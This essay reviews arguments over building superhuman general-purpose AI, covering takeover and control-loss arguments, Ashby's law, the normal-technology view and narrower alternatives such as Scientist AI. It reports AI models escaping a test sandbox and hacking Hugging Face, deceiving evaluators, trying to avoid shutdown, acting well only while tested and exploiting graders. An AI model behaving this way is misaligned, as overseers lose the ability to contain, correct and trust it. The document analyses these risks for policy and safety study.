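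A lead can also give a developer time to make its AI safer. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to "burn" some of its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically once a competitor catches up. But he estimates this lead at a few months, and it doesn't improve safety if the developer uses it to go faster.

Trump says he will not "stifle growth" of AI, which he says will be bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Amodei, by contrast, asked AI companies in September 2026 to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, which suggests that people competing to build AI don't necessarily want to go faster.

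Rivalry between countries gives each a reason to match or exceed the others in whatever matters for security, which might mean narrow systems for cyberdefense or for guiding drones. It is a reason to build superhuman general-purpose AI only if a rival is likely to build it, or if generality brings an advantage that a collection of specialized systems could not match. If every country stopped at expert-level AI, none would need to go further to keep up.

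### Defense and safety research

Some supporters think powerful AI may be the best protection against other people's AI. Bostrom suggests a superintelligence that did what its builders intended could counter new biological weapons, help countries avoid war and warn leaders about the likely results of their decisions. He also points out that a pause would leave people exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI without better AI to help them.

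To stop an attack, though, defenders need AI that is good enough at the relevant task, such as designing vaccines or finding software flaws before criminals do. This is a reason to build AI that is capable in particular fields. If attackers use general systems to combine skills from several fields, defenders may need some generality too, but they would not need superhuman general-purpose AI unless the attackers had it.

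The argument from safety research is more specific to superhuman general-purpose AI. Until such a system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and hope their methods will work on stronger ones. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" once they have such a system. They could examine it, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. In his model, safety research goes very fast for a few weeks or months, then somewhat less fast for about a year. It then returns to its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow. That is why he prefers a short pause at the end of development to a long one now.

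These durations are assumptions, and the whole schedule depends on researchers being able to confine the system while they study it. There is some evidence against that. According to Roytburg, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident arguably taught researchers something they would not have learned from a weaker system, but a superhuman system that escaped in the same way might not leave them a chance to apply the lesson.

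Tests may also reveal less than decision-makers need to know. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system that recognized a test and behaved well until it ended would be even harder to judge. Bostrom also stresses that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

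The argument for building superhuman AI in order to learn how to make it safe is also somewhat circular, because nobody would need to align it if nobody built it. The argument is persuasive only to people who already believe, for other reasons, that such a system should or will be built. It gives them a good reason to study each generation closely before building the next, and to keep the strongest systems in the laboratory for longer.

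### Is it inevitable?

Many people who work on AI assume that someone will build superhuman general-purpose AI regardless of what anyone else does. Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", unless the risks derail everything, because powerful market forces drive it. Aguirre puts the world's annual economic output at $100 trillion, and companies that replaced human labor could hope to capture a significant fraction of it. A company that stopped development would lose customers to its competitors, and a country that stopped would fear falling behind.

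A pause might only postpone the result, or make it worse. Bostrom warns that research could move to less scrupulous developers or into secret programs, and that an exemption for national security could push it into the military. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively once the pause ended. In an extreme case, dangerous systems would eventually run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

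Yet Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban and that superintelligence would never be built, which could not happen if it were inevitable. Amodei's essay contains a similar tension, since it lists useful technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back, including nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators. Aguirre, who thinks superhuman AI is "far from inevitable", also cites restraint on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, space weapons, environmentally destructive processes and the bioengineering of humans. The table shows how far restraint went in some of these cases.

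| Technology | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties and inspections slowed their spread, but nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 convention banned them, but the Soviet Union kept a large secret program |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | A 1967 treaty banned them, and no state is known to have stationed any there |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Countries phased out nearly all of them after a 1987 agreement, helped by affordable substitutes |
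| Heritable gene editing in humans | Many countries ban it; a scientist in China announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison |
| Nuclear power | Public opposition and high costs slowed it in many countries, but hundreds of reactors still operate |
| Civilian supersonic flight | The United States banned it over land in 1973, and the Concorde, always expensive to run, retired in 2003 |
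| Mobile phones | They spread through ordinary markets, even in very poor countries |

Restraint has rarely been total, but it has often been enough to keep a technology rare for decades. According to Amodei, people nearly always adopt technologies they can choose individually, such as phones, while the technologies that stall tend to be those that need a collective political decision, such as nuclear power. Using a chatbot is an individual choice, but building a data center for a record training run is more like building a reactor, because it takes a lot of land, electricity and money, and neighbors and governments can see it. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, which gives governments a place to enforce limits.

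None of these precedents matches superhuman AI closely. Biological weapons had little commercial value, and the ozone agreement was easier because other chemicals could do the same work. Supersonic airliners would not have given their owners military dominance. Nuclear weapons are the closest case in that respect, but the first nuclear powers built theirs before any treaties prohibited it, and most have kept them. A government trying to prevent superhuman AI would have to limit something that is commercially valuable, militarily attractive and, if Amodei is right, capable of saving millions of lives. But it would be acting before anyone had the technology.

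Competition pushes developers towards generality and capability, since a broader model has more customers and a more capable one wins them from rivals. General-purpose AI at roughly human level already exists, and copies of its weights are on computers all over the world, so recalling it would be very hard. But superhuman systems do not yet exist, and the record gives no strong reason to think governments could not delay them.

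Even if superhuman AI were inevitable, that would be an odd reason for a particular company to build it, since it would arrive without that company's work. The company could still argue that it would build it more safely than its competitors, but this is the rivalry argument again, and its strength depends on the company's safety record.

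## What is the case against building it?

Most arguments for building superhuman general-purpose AI assume that people would stay in control of it. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, argues that they probably would not. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Companies are competing to build more capable general-purpose AI, and each generation helps to build the next.
2. If nothing interrupts this process, it will produce AI far more capable than human experts and institutions.
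3. People could not control AI like that.
4. Once people lost control, things might go well or badly, but we would have no say in which.
5. Weaker AI can provide most of the benefits, and we can always build the stronger kind later, so we shouldn't take the gamble now.

### How AI could outgrow us

Alan Turing gave an early version of the warning in a 1951 lecture that Aguirre quotes. Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

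Aguirre also describes a feedback loop that had already started by 2024, with engineers using AI to write code, design chips, improve training algorithms and train other AI systems. People still did most of the work of developing each new generation, but AI could take over more of it each time. Success also attracts money and talent, so the loop would continue for a while even if AI's own contribution stayed small.

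How fast the loop runs depends on whether each generation takes less time than the last. Suppose the first takes a year, and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The time for *n* generations is then:

years = (1 − *r*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.7, ten generations take 3.2 years, and no number of generations takes more than three years and four months. If *r* is 1.1, ten generations take about 16 years. AI's help with research lowers *r*, while harder problems, slow experiments and the time needed to build chip factories raise it. Aguirre expects rapid progress, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because slower progress would reach the same point and leave people more time to react.

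He also thinks that the last step, from expert-level AI to superintelligence, would be short. Developers could run many copies of an expert-level system at high speed, and the copies could share what they learned by exchanging updates to their weights, which human brains can't do. In the 2025 version of the essay, Aguirre says that people could still prevent this step, especially if only a few developers had expert-level systems and none felt pressure to race.

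### Would it care, and would it obey?

An AI system might understand exactly what people want and still not care. Aguirre compares it to a psychopath who knows what others consider right and can act accordingly when it is useful. Developers can reward a model for good behavior, but a model that only pretended to care would earn the same reward. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and harder to achieve after a shutdown. A system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have a reason to gather power and resist correction. In tests, current models have already deceived evaluators and tried to avoid shutdown.

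Aguirre concedes that existing training methods work surprisingly well on existing models. These models understand ordinary requests, and he thought in 2024 that they could not plan elaborate deceptions. But he says nobody has a method, even in theory, that would reliably work on much stronger systems. His claim is about current research, and someone might still find such a method.

Several companies hope to use each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre mocks this plan with a story about a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. The company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its managers and shareholders already care about ferns. If each of a dozen handovers preserved 95% of the original intention, only about 54%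 would survive (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). But the story omits that developers can check each new system against their original aims and correct it, at least until the systems become too advanced for them to judge.

Even if someone solved that problem and built AI that cared about people, it couldn't be both completely obedient and completely benevolent, because people sometimes ask for harmful things. Chatbots already refuse to help people make poison. Aguirre treats such refusals as a mild, early form of control loss, and expects a benevolent superintelligence to overrule people in much larger matters. People might enjoy living in that world, but they would no longer control it.

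This sets a very high standard for control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that no one has or needs absolute control over anything. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep, and a pharmacist can reject a forged prescription without taking control of the hospital. The conflict between obedience and benevolence becomes serious when the AI sets the limits and nobody can change them.

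### Delegation and Ashby's law

People might also give control away. If an AI system keeps giving good advice, its users will follow it more often, and those who insist on checking everything will lose out to competitors who don't. Aguirre asks at what point a person's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

Chin and colleagues describe some evidence that people supervise AI badly and lose skills when they rely on it. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had reportedly written. Seven people were involved in approving the campaign. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and staff added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. In randomized trials, researchers gave people an AI assistant for school-level problems and then took it away without warning.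 In the fraction task, those people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Both examples are small, and the trials tested only short-term effects, but they suggest that taking a task back from AI can be harder than handing it over.

Aguirre thinks superhuman AI would make supervision impossible in principle, and cites the law of requisite variety. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used "variety" to mean the number of different states that something can be in. A controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a formula, which is easiest to follow with variety measured in bits:

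*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

*D* stands for the disturbances, *R* for the controller's responses and *E* for the outcomes it tries to keep steady. *K* is buffering, the variety that disappears without any action by the controller, as when thick walls keep a house warm.

Suppose a controller faces eight possible disturbances (three bits) and has two possible responses (one bit), with no buffering. At least two bits of variety remain, so the controller can't reduce the number of different outcomes below four. To get the same outcome every time, it would need eight responses.

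Aguirre argues that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two are so different that "control" would not apply. Aguirre says the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he acknowledges in a footnote that the supporting results are less thorough than real mathematical proofs.

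The law does not support such a strong claim. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that the popular version, which ignores buffering, "does not hold in general". For example, a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, making its random movements more or less frequent.

The formula also covers only disturbances that affect the outcomes someone cares about. A taxi passenger who wants to get to the station doesn't have to match every turn of the steering wheel. And a controller can use a helper with more variety than it has itself, as the shepherd does with the dog. Ashby's last chapter is about this kind of amplification.

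A passenger can rely on a taxi driver because the driver is trying to reach the station, but would have to check every turn if the driver were a kidnapper. Ashby's law is likewise a much bigger problem for people supervising AI if the AI works against them. Whether it would do so is again the alignment question.

Speed makes the problem worse. Chin and colleagues note that a thermostat can't keep a room comfortable if it measures the temperature only once a year, however powerful the heater is. A person with an off switch only has to choose between leaving the system on and turning it off, but has to notice the danger while the switch still works.

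### What would rivals do?

Finally, suppose a developer builds AI that is loyal, controllable and strong enough to change the balance of power. Other governments, some with nuclear weapons, would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. Aguirre expects one of three results: a devastating war breaks out, several hostile powers end up with their own superhuman AI, or one group uses its AI to take over the others. If several powers have it, competition will push each to delegate more and more to AI.

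Such a conflict could start just because rivals believed there had been a breakthrough, even if the AI was weaker than they feared. But governments don't always attack a rival that is pulling ahead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb. That history fits Aguirre's second outcome better than the first. He also sees a possible way out, because American and Soviet leaders eventually accepted that neither side could win a nuclear war and agreed to reduce their weapons.

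Aguirre argues that people can stay in control only if they avoid four problems: AI that doesn't care about human aims, AI that overrules its users for their own good, excessive delegation, and conflict between rivals. These problems aren't independent, because a reliable way to make AI care about human aims would also make delegation much safer. If the chance of avoiding each was 80%, the chance of avoiding all four would therefore be higher than the 41% it would be if they were independent.

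### *Control Inversion*

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) extends the argument and defines meaningful human control more carefully than the earlier essays did. People have such control if they can understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. By this definition, a chatbot that refuses to explain poisons can still be under control, as long as someone can change the rule that makes it refuse.

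The paper also distinguishes control from alignment. An aligned system shares people's goals, while a controlled one is one people can correct when it doesn't. Aguirre argues that control puts people in a contest with something faster and more strategic than they are, and that they would lose whatever limits they set at the start.

He then argues that even perfect alignment wouldn't leave people meaningfully in charge. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the speed of the company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff get 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that the employees would mean well but would find ways around a boss who was hardly ever available, and gradually shift decisions to themselves. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

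Unlike the company's executive, who can't make the staff stand still overnight, developers can pause an AI system or run it more slowly. Competition might stop them, because a developer that kept pausing its AI would fall behind one that didn't. The analogy therefore depends on competition, the third part of Aguirre's argument, more than it first appears to.

*Control Inversion* is less absolute than the fern story. Aguirre allows that people might be able to control a superintelligence if developers mathematically verified its behavior, took extreme care and expanded its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require companies to reverse nearly all their current priorities. His claim is therefore mainly about how companies are building AI now, which makes it easier to defend.

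### Other warnings of takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a harsher conclusion, that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Training shapes behavior without letting developers precisely control what a system ends up wanting. They compare it to evolution, which favored ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but whose descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with similarly strange preferences would use the world's resources for its own purposes. People would get only one attempt at controlling it, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

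Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends almost entirely on AI not caring about us. Solving alignment would answer most of it, but not Aguirre's concerns about delegation and war. Aguirre also thinks uncontrolled AI might turn out well for people, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any goal it could end up with would be fatal.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is less pessimistic. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he estimated a 22% chance that people will build AI that takes over. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he warned that training rewards AI for results people can measure, which may differ from what they want. For instance, an AI rewarded for reducing complaints about crime might suppress complaints instead of preventing crime.

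That is easier to investigate than the general claim that nobody knows how to make AI care, because researchers can measure how often a model exploits flaws in its grading and whether a change in training makes it stop. Christiano's view is also compatible with control being possible. A chance of about one in five could be reason enough to stop or slow down, even if researchers only needed more time to find a solution.

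### What does generality add?

AI can cause serious harm without being general or superhuman. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used AI to flag "high-risk" benefit claimants and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Chin and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of people losing control through systems far below superintelligence. A narrow expert system in virology could be much more dangerous if it helped someone design a pathogen.

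Aguirre lists ten dangers besides the loss of control, including mass surveillance, arms races and the end of human culture. They don't all depend on the same properties. The table gives a rough assessment of four dangers, with job loss and loss of control each split in two.

| Risk | Capability it needs | Generality it needs | Autonomy it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing jobs in one occupation | Good enough at that work, and cheaper | Low | Moderate |
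| Replacing most workers | Human level or above in most occupations | Very high | High |
| Weapons misuse | Expert level or above in one field | Low, though breadth helps a beginner | Low |
| Extreme concentration of power | Expert level in many kinds of work | High | High |
| Gradual loss of control | Reliable enough for people to trust | High | High |
| Hostile takeover | Superhuman at planning, hacking and persuasion | Moderate to high | Very high |

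Generality matters most for employment. Aguirre remarks in a footnote that "a tool that can do everything leaves little relevance for the tool-wielder". When machines took over one kind of work in the past, people could move to another. A system that could learn new jobs as quickly as people do would take over that work too, so adaptability matters as well as breadth.

Generality also lets a person or a small group do without other people. Keep the Future Human gives the example of a research hospital where one system analyzes patient data, reads every new medical paper, designs treatments, runs clinical trials and schedules the staff. A criminal gang could use a similar system to hack, spy on and blackmail thousands of victims at once while designing new schemes. Today a gang, or a dictator, needs specialists and subordinates, some of whom will refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police.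 A broad system would remove that obstacle, even if it was no better than the people it replaced.

An AI system would need fewer skills to take over than to do everyone's job. It would need a handful of skills that worked together and enough adaptability to deal with obstacles it had never seen, but it wouldn't need to know how to cook or teach history. A ban that defined generality only by the number of tasks a system could do might therefore miss a system capable of a takeover.

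Generality also means that a single flaw can cause failures in many fields at once. A flaw in a model that only translates affects translators and their clients, but if the same model also handles loans, medical notes and computer code, the flaw could cause failures there too. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model access that businesses bought through programming interfaces in late 2025. More suppliers would reduce the danger without making any model narrower.

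### A product without a defined use

Some critics object to general systems without assuming that superintelligence is possible. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that attempts to build AGI break the basic rules of safe engineering. Most of the paper traces the ideas behind AGI to older movements, including eugenics, but the engineering objection doesn't depend on that history.

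Engineers normally begin by specifying what a product is for and the conditions in which it should work. They can then test a bridge against the heaviest traffic it should carry, or a drug on patients with the disease it should treat. Developers can't write such a specification for a system meant to do everything, for everyone, in any setting, so they can't test it this way. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to build systems with a well-defined scope.

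If a developer tests a system on 10,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for requests of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000 (the "rule of three"). At 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 dangerous answers a day. The estimate also applies only if real requests resemble the tested ones, so the test is little help in predicting how the system will perform when people find a new use for it.

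Superhuman capability makes testing harder still, because testers may not be able to tell whether an answer is right. They can use a proof checker for mathematics but not for advice on how to run a country.

The usual reply is that people have no defined scope either. We test them for particular jobs, so a surgeon and a pilot take different exams. Regulators could likewise approve a general model for writing medical notes and forbid its use in surgery. But this would protect people only if the provider could confine the model to its approved uses, and companies currently sell the same model to the public for almost any purpose.

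Gebru and Torres object to generality, so their argument applies to today's chatbots as much as to superhuman AI. They would go further than Aguirre, who objects to generality only when it is combined with high capability and autonomy. His Tool AI can include a general system at roughly human level.

*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of AGI as a research goal, describing six traps. One is that people appear to agree when they mean different things by the term. Another, "generality debt", is putting off decisions about what a system is for and who will use it, in the hope that a general system will make them unnecessary. The paper recommends that researchers choose more specific goals, pursue a variety of them, and let more people take part in the choice.

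A vague goal can still be a good one. "Curing cancer" is vague, since cancer is many diseases, yet it has organized a lot of useful research. But cancer researchers eventually have to name a disease, a treatment and a measure of success, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask AI researchers to be just as specific. Their argument would hold even if superhuman AI turned out to be safe, so it supports spending research money differently more than it supports a ban.

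### AI as normal technology

The best-known reply to warnings like Aguirre's is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They use the comparison to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a technology and putting it to use. As a review in Jotwell explains, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms is diffusion. Invention can be fast while diffusion takes decades. Factories, for instance, got little benefit from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan's slides on the paper add that a model's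 test results don't show whether products built on it are useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving and could contribute to disasters, but they reject several other parts of the argument that humans could lose control of AI.

| The claim | Their answer |
|---|---|
| AI will far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks | In some important tasks, such as forecasting political events, there may be little room to outdo people who have good tools |
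| Greater capability will bring AI power | Power depends on what people let a system do, and they will want to see it succeed at minor tasks first |
| People can't supervise something so much faster than they are | They don't have to check every action; they can use audits, restricted access and automatic cutoffs |
| Competition forces people to give up control | Unsafe products can lose too, as self-driving car companies found after serious accidents |

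Narayanan and Kapoor's answer on supervision fits the weaker reading of Ashby's law. An electrical fuse is much simpler than the equipment it protects and works faster than any person, but the equipment isn't trying to get around it. If an AI did try to get around its controls, their argument would depend more on people's reluctance to give it power in the first place.

They also doubt that AI will be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Chin and colleagues mention some evidence to the contrary from controlled debates in which GPT-4, given basic demographic details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

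People were still arguing about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay a year after it appeared. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called whether AI is normal the fundamental question. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

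The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute them either, because most of it was invention in their sense. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they criticized readers who adopted their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, since one product should not change anyone's idea of where AI is heading. Abandoning the view over one impressive model would be just as hasty. But a long run of strong results is better evidence, and it makes it look less likely that AI will have little room to outdo people, as they predicted.

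Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace most workers within a few years. It is a weaker reply to Aguirre's argument about a feedback loop, which can run inside a handful of AI companies. A company that builds a better AI research assistant can give it to its own researchers the same day, without waiting for law firms, hospitals or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that a highly capable system in a laboratory has no power over the rest of the world until people grant it some. If that is true, society may have decades to adapt, but slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection against a system that could take power by hacking or by winning over a few key people.

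## Could narrower or less autonomous AI deliver the same benefits?

Most opponents of superhuman general-purpose AI still want the medicines and scientific discoveries that its supporters promise. They think developers could deliver most of these benefits with AI that is narrower, is less autonomous or has no goals. Four proposals for such AI differ mainly in what they give up.

| Proposal | What it gives up | What it keeps |
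|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Anthony Aguirre) | At least one of high autonomy, high generality and superhuman capability | The other two, with guarantees |
| Comprehensive AI Services (Eric Drexler) | Generality in any single system | General ability across the whole collection |
| Scientist AI (Yoshua Bengio) | Goals, and most ways of acting on the world | Generality and superhuman capability |
| Humanist superintelligence (Microsoft) | Some generality and autonomy | Superhuman skill in chosen fields |

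### Tool AI

Systems that are high in only one of the three properties worry Aguirre least. A bot that bids in auctions, for example, acts on its own but is neither general nor especially capable. Systems that are high in two properties are more useful and need more care. They might include:

- an "oracle" that is general and superhuman but only answers questions
- a self-driving car, which is capable and autonomous but narrow
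- an office assistant that runs all sorts of errands online, but no better than an ordinary person would.

Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe. A chainsaw is dangerous too, but its owner can manage it more easily than a pet tiger.

Where a system does act on its own, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do. A guarantee here means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The figure has to account for how many copies are running. If one copy fails on average once in 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of continuous running, then 10,000 copies will produce about one failure an hour.

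By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure. Aguirre hopes that developers can use mathematical proof instead. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a program always stops when it receives a shutdown signal. AI's recent progress in writing computer-checked proofs makes it more plausible that they could do the same for long programs. But someone first has to state the property in mathematical terms. This is easy for "stops within a second of the signal", but nobody knows how to do it for "never manipulates its user".

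Aguirre would also let developers combine tools into a larger system that is highly general and capable, provided that people control it and no single part comes close to full AGI. This is the loosest part of the proposal, because adding a program that keeps giving the parts new work makes the system autonomous as well, even though each part still looks like a tool.

### General ability from many services

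Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea of combining limited systems in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In his model, each AI service does a bounded task with a limited budget and deadline, then stops. Someone who needs a medical leaflet in Welsh might use one service to translate it and another to check the dosages. If no suitable service exists, another service develops one. Together, the services could eventually do anything people wanted, including AI research, without any one of them having general ability or a long-term aim.

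Drexler took seriously the danger from agents, meaning AI systems that act in pursuit of a goal. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his remark that "their importance is assumed, not debated". The post itself warns that anyone who could build a well-behaved general system could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent, whether or not the parts were tools.

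Drexler's picture has partly come true. Developers now divide large jobs among many AI agents and have some of them check the others' work. But these agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, not separate specialists. A copy that reviews another copy's work may miss the same errors.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants AI to be general and capable but have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. It proposes a "Scientist AI" with high intelligence, very little ability to act and no goals. This AI would estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

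Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

1. **Separate claims from facts.** If a company's press release says its drug works, the system records that the company said so on that date. Whether the drug works remains an open question.
2. **Predict.** A neural network learns to estimate how likely statements are, given everything in the data. For hard questions, a second component proposes possible explanations, which the network evaluates and averages over.
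3. **Guard.** Separate software decides whether to release the answer, and withholds it if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

The first stage matters because a system that only imitates text would learn to repeat the press release. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the drug works, and that the company would announce success 95% of the time if it did and 60% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the announcement should raise the probability to:

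(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 40%

The guard compares the probability of harm if the system answers, *p*, with the probability if it stays silent, *q*. It withholds the answer when:

ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] − ln[*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] > *α*

Here *α* is a threshold that people choose. The left side is 0.70 if answering would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, and 0.69 if it would raise the risk from one in a million to two in a million. The rule therefore limits even remote dangers, but it might also block useful answers whose risks are negligible.

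Developers usually reward chatbots for answers that people like, which can teach them to flatter or manipulate. Scientist AI's training would reward it only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would make it very unlikely to become dangerous by accident, because serious harm would require many answers to be wrong in a coordinated way. If a disaster required 20 particular errors, each independent and with a 1 in 10 chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. A hidden goal would make the errors occur together, so the argument depends on training not pushing the system towards one.

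The paper proves a bound of this kind under stated assumptions, but it gives requirements for the first stage rather than a finished method. The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse or dangers that don't show up in the data. The 2025 paper also explains how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing that and reporting the result.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, which will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in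 check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI.

The case for Scientist AI rests on theory so far, and it is too early to say whether such a system can match ordinary models. The approach may also come to include agents, since LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes larger agentic systems built on the predictor as a direction of its current research.

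### Humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, proposes superhuman AI for particular fields, with limits on its autonomy. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Until shortly before then, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred the company from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025).

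Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and it correctly diagnosed 85% of them, compared with about 20% for doctors. The comparison gave the system an advantage, because the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines.

MAI-DxO is also less narrow than it sounds, because it runs on a general language model. The software has the model act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge each other. It got its best result with OpenAI's o3, which scored about 79% without the software, so most of the diagnostic skill came from the general model. The software made a bigger difference to cost, since a cheaper version scored 80% while spending about 70% less on tests than o3 alone.

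Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, describes the company later taking a similar approach, building its own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, is hardly specialized. In practice, humanist superintelligence looks more like a promise about how Microsoft will use general AI than a way to avoid building it. Suleyman also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely.

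### How much would we lose?

Aguirre thinks that if we stopped short of superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He points out that we already have nuclear physicists, so we can advance nuclear physics without building an AI that is itself a nuclear physicist. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who guessed that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth if people kept finding new uses for them.

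Narrow scientific systems are the best evidence on his side.

| System | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicting protein shapes | Predictions for over 200 million proteins |
| GraphCast (2023) | Ten-day weather forecasts | More accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures, in under a minute on one chip |
| GenCast (2024) | Forecasting the range of possible weather up to 15 days ahead | More accurate than the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures |
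| AlphaGenome (2025) | Predicting the effects of changes in DNA | As good as or better than the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests |

Google DeepMind built all four. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much training compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Some specialized models take far more. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per letter, its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's total.

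These systems needed a great deal of data with known answers. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over five decades, and GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather records. Many important problems have no comparable dataset, and general models are most useful for these. There is no database of 100,000 solved cases of Alzheimer's, for example, and a researcher studying the disease has to combine evidence from genetics, brain scans and failed drug trials.

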